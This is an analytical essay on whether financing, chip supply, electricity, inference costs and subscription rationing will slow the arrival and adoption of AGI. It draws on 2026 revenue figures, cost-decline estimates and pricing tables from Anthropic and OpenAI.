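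Developers of five data centres borrowed another $15.2 billion to house the chips, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme, so Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for deals of this size. But the partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which would take roughly $700 billion at the first deal's price, and it is much less clear whether suppliers could guarantee debt on that scale.

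Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The quarter's operating loss came mainly from $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching scheme and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic rents about half of its compute this way, so it is probably shorter of chips than of money.

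The cloud companies that own most of the data centres are closer to a financial limit. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the five largest was growing 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing only 23 percent. At those rates, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in that quarter. They remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a building or server over its useful life, but they have to fund further growth in spending from savings, borrowing or new shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

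### Chips and memory

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the two. Memory has risen from 52 percent of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent. Such shortages have not stopped growth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped.

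Chip manufacturing capacity is a more serious limit, but it is further off. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity, and 80,000 Hours points out that after one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

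Even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20 percent a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30 percent a year, total output of compute grows by a little over 50 percent a year. With the 49 percent improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, it would grow by almost 80 percent. The ASML figure is an informed judgement based largely on remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel, not a published production limit. More investment could also raise it. TSMC's capital spending over the past five years came to about $150 billion, less than the four cloud companies spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But new factories take years to build, and a war over Taiwan could destroy most of the existing ones.

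### Electricity and grid connections

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, and cites a RAND estimate of 8.4 percent. A tenfold expansion from there by 2030 would raise the share to 40 percent or more, which would require building a huge number of power plants. But if the supply of ASML's chipmaking machines limits growth in compute to 50 percent a year, there won't be enough chips for a tenfold expansion in two years, which would relieve much of the pressure on electricity.

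The price of electricity matters little compared with the cost of building a data center. Even if electricity made up all of a one-gigawatt site's running costs, tripling its price would add $1.8 billion a year to a project that cost $38 billion to build. So companies can afford to outbid other users for power or pay for expensive generators.

Time is a bigger problem, because land is not much use without a large grid connection, permits and equipment. A company that lacks them has to wait or find a partner that has them. Anthropic's five new sites, each with 168 to 430 megawatts of computing equipment, belong to several developers, who can build at the same time. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity available in 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026.

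Plans for the largest sites suggest that growth in computing capacity will slow somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would reach four times Colossus 2's capacity by January 2028, but the site Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have only about 2.5 times Colossus 2's capacity. A company can still combine several sites for one training run.

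### Which limit comes first

Companies are currently waiting for data-centre capacity to be finished. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre space, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Delays like this limit compute growth to about 2.5-fold a year, which is still very fast.

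Money probably becomes the next limit, in 2028. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives analysts' average forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies. The table combines these forecasts with a 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This rough calculation assumes that AI's share of the spending stays constant and ignores chips that wear out.

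| Year | Forecast capital spending | Growth in compute sold | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

If the analysts are right, slower growth in investment will limit the growth of compute a year before ASML's supply of lithography machines would. But they may well be too cautious. Their average forecast for investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reports, and they may be reluctant to predict large increases several years ahead. If investment does keep growing quickly, lithography becomes the most likely limit from about 2029, with electricity almost as likely.

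None of these limits would stop AI progress. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years, and each new generation of chips would be better than the last.

### Why the odds may be highest before about 2030

80,000 Hours argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while its inputs are growing fastest. Compute and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and AI hasn't taken over much of the research, progress slows and AGI becomes less likely to arrive in any given year.

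A simple calculation shows the size of the drop. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective compute the milestone needs, but gives each further tenfold increase a 10 percent chance of reaching it. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, slightly more than one tenfold increase, and the yearly chance of reaching the milestone is about 11 percent. If compute growth falls to 1.6-fold a year, the yearly chance is 7 percent. If algorithmic progress also slows to half its old pace, the chance is about 4 percent.

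The article's rough odds, which assume no major pause, imply a drop at the mild end of that range. They are 40 percent for transformative AI in the next few years, 30 percent for a later arrival before 2036 and 30 percent for everything else. If the first period lasts through 2029, the chance during it is about 16 percent a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance is then about 11 percent a year until 2036. The argument therefore supports a yearly chance that peaks before 2030, but not the claim that AGI will arrive by then or never.

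It also assumes that more compute and research are what AI lacks. AI might instead need years of data from real workplaces, or robots that can learn by doing. In that case, the yearly chance of AGI arriving could rise after 2030 as companies use AI in more places.

### Whether revenue can pay for more growth

Spending could keep multiplying if AI earned enough to pay for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth was speeding up, whereas companies of this size normally slow down.

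If that revenue triples every year, it will pass $1.2 trillion, the analysts' figure for cloud investment in 2028, around November of that year. If it doubles every year, it will do so in early 2030. Both companies have large running costs, so revenue overstates their profit. Even so, with tripling, lenders would have good reason to finance another expansion before lithography becomes the main limit. With doubling, investors would probably have to fund growth for a year or two before revenue was high enough to justify it.

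The latest quarter fits either case. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, after rising 144 percent in the second. Four quarters of 47 percent growth would still more than quadruple revenue. However, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and much of the boom may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use around the end of 2025. You and Bye think growth could slow unless AI passes another such threshold, such as handling large projects or general office work.

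The two companies' revenue can't keep tripling for long. Six more years of tripling would make it as large as today's world economy. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will already have transformed the economy, in which case the milestone has very likely been reached.

### How much a slowdown delays the date

The following example is illustrative. It supposes that the milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

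| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the trend in frontier training | 3-fold | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold, the trend in chips sold | 3-fold | 3.4 |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 4.4 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold, half the old pace | 6.8 |
| 1.6-fold | 9-fold, twice the old pace | 2.6 |

A fall from fourfold to 1.6-fold growth in compute delays the milestone by about 19 months if the fall starts now. If it starts after two more years of fast growth, the delay is less than six months, because most of the increase will already have happened. If spending follows the analysts' forecasts and compute for frontier training grows only as fast as total compute, the 1,000-fold increase arrives at the end of 2030.

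The last two rows matter most. With fewer chips for experiments, algorithmic progress would slow too. Two years after compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.6-fold a year, a company would have 16 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. If compute for experiments fell by the same proportion, Greenblatt's formula from the previous section puts algorithmic progress at 44 percent of its normal pace. AI labour could make up for this if it sped up researchers 4.5 times. Some estimates of Anthropic's present uplift are higher than that and others are well below it, so how much a chip shortage would matter depends on which estimates are right.

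### When a financing shock would cost years

In this example, if a crisis stopped compute from growing for a year and fourfold growth then resumed without catching up, the milestone would slip by only seven months, because algorithms would keep improving. Compute can also grow without record investment. If spending fell to half its 2026 level and stayed there, the world's total compute would still grow by about 50 percent a year, and the milestone would arrive almost two years late.

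A delay of several years would therefore require investment to fall by half or more and stay low for years. The fall would have to come soon, before companies finish the data centres now under construction. The milestone would also have to be far away, because if it needs only ten times today's effective compute, a drop to 1.6-fold growth delays it by about six months. Finally, AI labour would have to be a poor substitute for the lost experiments.

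A crash would also have to hurt the leading developers to slow their growth in compute. They use less than half of the world's AI compute, so if a crash spared their income, they could rent chips cheaply from companies that no longer wanted them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover more than three and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending, although that spending is rising fast.

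Falling share prices alone did not make Alphabet or Amazon cut their spending plans for 2026. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its value in one day in October, its worst trading day ever, partly because its search business was growing more slowly than investors had hoped. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after it reported spending $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the past year.

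A default by a large AI developer would be more serious. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the Anthropic deal, and lenders would probably charge much more to finance the next deal, or refuse to. But a developer is most likely to default if customers stop paying more for better models. That would probably mean progress had already slowed for technical reasons, so part of any delay after a crash would have happened anyway.

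## How the cost of running AI delays its use

A company with enough chips to train an AGI still has to run it, and at first that could cost far more than employing the people it would replace. How long employers wait to use it depends on the starting cost and how quickly that cost falls.

### What a finished piece of work costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes computation, and larger models need more per token. A model that reasons at length before answering may write thousands of tokens for one question, and an agent that works on software for hours can process millions.

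Developers can often get a better result by running a model many times and keeping the best answer, or by setting many agents to work at once. Both multiply the cost, and so do failures. If an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, it will complete only one in 16 eight-hour tasks. A user who needs one success then pays for 16 attempts on average instead of two, and each attempt is four times as long. The cost per success is therefore 32 times as high, while a person's wages for the longer task are only four times as high.

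Someone also has to check the work, unless a computer can test it. Suppose a professional does a task in eight hours for $640. An agent uses $100 of tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person paid $80 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt. On average, one good result takes two attempts, which cost $200 in tokens and $160 in checking. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall from $360 to $175, nearly all of it for checking.

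*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a real project with this pattern. An agent ran AI experiments over about ten weeks and used tens of millions of tokens, which would cost a few hundred dollars at $5 per million. While the agent was active, a researcher spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns. At $80 an hour, this supervision would have cost $4,000 to $8,000 if it took place every working day. The experiments also used about 2,400 hours of chip time. The study does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

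### A forecast that turned on running costs

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treated cost as one of the biggest obstacles. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for a forecasting contest. The contest's definition of AGI required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less. They took human cost to mean $25 an hour and assumed that the systems had to be in use on a large scale. They then estimated the chance of each of ten necessary steps, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded.

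| Step by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
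| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The 16 percent comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, well above most earlier estimates. An Nvidia H100 chip could do about 10^15 useful operations per second, and they assumed it would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The $25 also had to cover training and any robot body, so the cost had to fall at least 100,000-fold.

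They expected hardware to provide a tenfold or hundredfold improvement. The rest had to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they divided the possibilities into ten equally likely levels, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. Combining these levels with their hardware forecast gave a 16 percent probability that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run. With a limit of five times human cost, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the same calculation gives about 26 percent.

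Critics of this kind of forecast object that multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps nearly always gives a low number. Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and even ten at 90 percent give only 35 percent. The multiplication is still valid if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. This is hard to do because the steps share causes. AI that automates research, for example, could improve algorithms, chips and robots at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and said they had allowed for such links. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today, but would also face more regulation and a greater risk of war.

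Their cost step does not seem to follow this rule. It gives each level of computation the same odds whether or not anyone has found working algorithms. But researchers could hardly have developed and tested a system that needed more than 100 brains' worth of computation. Leaving out the three levels above that raises the 16 percent to about 23 percent, so the correlation matters, but much less than the brain estimate.

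That 16 percent estimate now seems much too low for non-physical work. At the assumed price, $25 buys an hour on ten H100s, which together perform between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computation assumed for the brain. Yet for a few dollars, AI agents already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person hours. These examples don't prove that AI could do every profession's work as cheaply, and they are little evidence about robots.

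If the chance that running costs fall far enough were raised to 90 percent, the final probability would rise only from 0.4 to about 2 percent. Anyone who thinks this kind of AGI is likely by 2043 also has to reject several of the other estimates, such as the 40 percent for fast learning.

### The falling price of a given result

Epoch AI has measured the fastest fall in cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The benchmark data start in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021, according to the full report, *The plunging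 price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, then compared models with similar scores. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about threefold a year, with a 90 percent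 interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026).

Users get most of these savings only by changing models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that existing models became only about 7 percent cheaper a year. At a constant level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, because new models offered more capability at similar prices. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the paper's price index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

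Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can do the job. This explains only part of the gap, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Zhu also measures the price per token, not per finished answer, so the index leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task either, but the data for that test were sparse and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs.

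Weighting models by how much people use them gives a result between these extremes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the list price of a given capability has fallen 71 percent a year, or 3.4-fold, since February 2024. The average price buyers paid per token fell only 17 percent a year, so they took most of the improvement as better AI rather than lower prices.

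### The rising price of the best result

The best available AI results are getting more expensive, even though any given result gets cheaper over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. That would pay for more than 37 hours of a professional's time at $80 an hour.

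Higher spending on running models explains much of the progress on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, scores would have risen only about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. Spending mattered much less for competition mathematics and software engineering, possibly because developers improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

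The last small gain in performance can be especially expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got the top score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, only 0.018 lower, for $16.50, less than a fifth of the cost. Two weaker models cost about $4 a task.

These are still small sums next to a researcher's wages. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether longer tasks would change that. He used a METR chart showing how each agent's time horizon grew as METR let it spend more. Dividing the spending by the time horizon gives an hourly cost to compare with about $120 for a human software engineer.

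At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more, because extra spending barely improved their performance. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord saw as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use would lag further and further behind METR's trend. However, the sample was small, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates.

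Ord's method also probably overstates the cost. It divides the spending limit by the agent's time horizon, but that limit has to cover the longest tasks the agent completes, which can take several times as long. METR's public data on individual runs give much lower figures. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful runs near the time horizon typically cost about 3 percent of human wages, with no upward trend. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, but including failures changes the figures little for most models. Capability therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than cost for ordinary software tasks.

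Record results can become more expensive even as earlier results get cheaper to match, because developers spend their savings on harder problems. Suppose a record result costs $1,000 this year and the price of any given result falls tenfold a year. Next year the same result costs $100, but the developer may spend $3,000 on a new record. Forecasts of the capability date are based on record results. The affordability date comes later, when the cost of matching an old record has fallen far enough.

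### Calculating the delay

If a system's running cost falls by the same factor every year, its cost after t years is the starting cost divided by that factor t times over. Setting this equal to the highest acceptable cost and solving for t gives

years of delay = ln(starting cost ÷ acceptable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take the invented system from the first section, which starts at 50 times human cost. To reach LEAP's limit of five times human cost, it must become ten times cheaper. At Roodman and Bye's 13-fold a year, this takes 2.303 ÷ 2.565, or 0.9 years, which is about 11 months. At threefold a year, the rate in that example, it takes about 2.1 years.

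| Estimate of the yearly fall | Years from 50 to 5 times human cost | Years from 50 times to equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold, cheapest route to a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5- to 10-fold, benchmark cost at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| 3.4-fold, token price weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 1.9 | 3.2 |
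| 3-fold, better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1.7-fold, unweighted token price (Zhu) | 4.5 | 7.7 |

The assumption that costs fall threefold a year is conservative because it leaves out cheaper hardware. If chips' performance per dollar also keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, costs would fall about 4.5-fold a year and the delay before they reach LEAP's limit would be a year and a half.

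Nobody knows what the first AGI will cost, so the factor of 50 is only an illustration. If the starting cost were ten times as high, the delay would grow by 11 months at the fastest rate of cost decline and by 2.1 years if costs fell threefold a year. Except at Zhu's rate, even a very expensive first system would become affordable within a few years. Running costs alone can't explain the gap between forecasts of AGI in 2027 and in 2050.

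### When the formula misleads

The cost of running AI may not delay its use at all. AI could spread through one profession after another and already be cheap in most of them by the time it surpasses people in the last. METR's data on software tasks make this plausible. But a company could reach that milestone early through an enormous run with thousands of agents, and then AI could initially cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as people doing the same work.

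The yearly fall isn't constant either. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold fall takes about six months at the early rate and 18 months at the later one, so the formula tends to overstate short delays and may understate long ones. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If the early fall is mostly a shrinking profit margin, it is a poor measure of how quickly the underlying cost is falling.

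Benchmark scores may make cheap models look better than they are. A small model can match an older leading model on science questions and still be worse at other tasks, whereas an AGI has to be good at nearly everything. Some models may also have seen test questions during training. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

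The cost of human supervision may hardly fall. LEAP's cost limit counts only inference, so supervision would not delay that milestone, but it would make employers slower to switch to AI. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the full cost of open-ended work, including retries and a person's approval, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Another commenter pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

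An expensive AGI could also shorten the delay in its own use by helping its developer research cheaper models. At $4,000 an hour it would be too expensive for most office work, but the developer might be willing to pay that for this research. If this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the cost would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and would reach LEAP's limit in just over one year instead of 2.1.

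Finally, a system can be affordable before there are enough chips for many people to use it. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an AGI that costs $400 an hour, or five times an $80 wage, occupies 160 H100s. The world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for only 125,000 copies even if the chips ran nothing else. Buyers would bid up the price of chip time, which could make the system too expensive again. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Three more years of 4.6-fold growth would allow about 12 million copies, still far fewer than the number of people who do non-physical work.

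## How subscriptions, usage limits and restricted release decide who has the strongest AI

There are too few chips to run AI for everyone who wants it, so the companies that own the models have to choose whom to serve. In 2026 they do this partly through prices and usage limits, and partly by withholding their strongest models from most customers.

### What customers can buy

Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly subscription with a usage allowance. Businesses and programmers more often pay per token through an API, which lets other software use a model. The US prices below come from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, as of 30 November 2026, and from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, *What is ChatGPT Plus* and *Introducing ChatGPT Go*.

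| Plan | Monthly price | Usage and access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | $0 | Limited use every five hours and every week |
| Claude Pro | $20 | More than Free; Fable, the strongest public Claude model, costs extra |
| Claude Max | $100 | Five times Pro; Fable for up to half of the weekly allowance |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly allowance; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |
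| ChatGPT Go | $8 | Ten times as many messages as the free plan, at launch |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Higher limits and more models than the free plan |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | Pro models, with the smallest Pro allowance |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | A larger allowance |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | The largest allowance, and a very fast mode |

Anthropic's larger subscriptions offer no bulk discount. Max costs five times as much as Pro for five times the usage, and Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro for ten times the weekly usage. Ultra was called "Max 20x" until the end of October. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the weekly allowance stayed the same when the name changed, so "20x" apparently never referred to weekly usage.

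On OpenAI's Pro plans, Fast mode uses up the allowance 2.5 times as quickly as standard mode, and Ultrafast, which only Pro 500 includes, uses it up eight times as quickly. Once the allowance runs out, subscribers can buy credits for some features and otherwise have to wait or switch to another model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at an API price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). At those rates, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30, more than a month of Claude Pro.

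### Why flat prices lead to rationing

A flat price works when most customers use roughly the same amount, or when heavy use costs the company little. Neither is true of agents. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them ask occasional questions and cost the company $5 each, while the other five run agents all day and cost $500 each. The company takes in $2,000 and spends $2,975.

Raising the price to $30 would just cover the cost if everyone stayed. But the light users, whose fees subsidize the heavy users, get the least for their money and would be the first to leave. If the company limits each subscriber to $50 worth of use, its costs fall to $725, and it can charge the five heavy users separately for anything above the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI now use roughly this system.

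Heavy use of AI agents is spreading. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for agents that write software and do other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10 percent of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold.

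Fable 5 shows how rationing works for a new model. Anthropic included it in paid subscriptions for only two weeks, from 9 to 22 June. After that, subscribers needed credits to use it until the company had enough capacity to include it again. By the end of November, the $100 plan included it again, up to a limit, but Pro subscribers still had to pay extra.

Usage limits can also rise. Anthropic raised the weekly limit for Claude Code, its programming agent, by 50 percent from 13 May to 19 August, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It then announced a permanent 25 percent increase from 14 September, according to Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026). If both increases start from the same standard limit, subscribers ended up with more usage than in April but a sixth less than in July.

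OpenAI moved the other way in the autumn, giving new Pro 200 subscribers a smaller allowance for the same $200. It said the change reflected "our increasingly efficient models". Subscribers could still get as much work done if newer models need fewer tokens for the same job, but they can't easily check this. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) reports that Nick Turley, OpenAI's product head, has floated phasing out unlimited plans, comparing them to "unlimited electricity".

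Businesses increasingly pay for AI by usage, and many are unhappy about the bills. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites research firm Gartner's projection that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It also mentions an index showing that token prices fell from over $2 per million in June to 99 cents in early September. Bills can still rise when prices halve, because a company that adopts agents may use many times as many tokens.

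Companies would have a reason to charge heavy users more even if chips were plentiful. In a LEAP survey from June and July 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that American chatbot users would have to be paid about $450 on average to give up chatbots for a month, more than 20 times the price of a basic subscription. Respondents thought a minority of heavy users accounted for much of that average, so the typical user probably values access far less, and no single price suits both groups.

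### What researchers inside OpenAI use

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at API list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 21 working days, that is about $50,000 a month, roughly 100 times the price of Pro 500, the most expensive consumer plan from either company. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

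The gap in usage is probably smaller than 100-fold, because a subscription can include more AI than the same money would buy at list prices. OpenAI doesn't say how much more. If Pro 500 included $2,500 worth of use at list prices, the median researcher would still get 20 times as much. This use should also cost OpenAI less than its list prices.

The figure has risen quickly. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's September report. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in about two months, which fits the monthly doubling Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day, so growth will have to slow soon.

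Each researcher's agents now do an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day. This figure measures only activity, and researchers still complain about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement. But agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that people came up with the ideas the company examined from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

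An outside laboratory could buy the same amount of AI through the API for about $600,000 a year per researcher, which is more than most researchers earn. Price is only part of the difference. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use at other organisations is lower and less even. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 13-fold in the company's legal department. Staff have good reason to experiment because they build the tools themselves and use them for free.

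Staff at AI companies also get new models first, and outsiders cannot buy this early access. OpenAI was already running training experiments on Astra-class models on 20 July, and it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Usage by its researchers jumped in late July, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that this was when staff gained access to the model. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its own dates imply that staff had a lead of at least six weeks over the public.

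### Models that companies hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It kept the model from everyone else because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of the same class for general use. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. The wait between restricted and general release was six to ten weeks, depending on when in April the restricted release took place.

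The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic launched a second version, Mythos 5, on the same day, but only for organisations that already had the preview. That version was not meant to be "safe for general use", according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026). The public therefore waited about two months for most of the model's abilities, and Anthropic set no date for general access to the rest.

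Safeguards like these could affect whether a future system counts as AGI. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system to surpass strong professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation. A system that refuses much of the work of a security tester or a virologist would arguably fail to meet this definition, even if it could do the work well. LEAP's panellists would have to decide whether a version that only approved organisations can buy is "commercially available".

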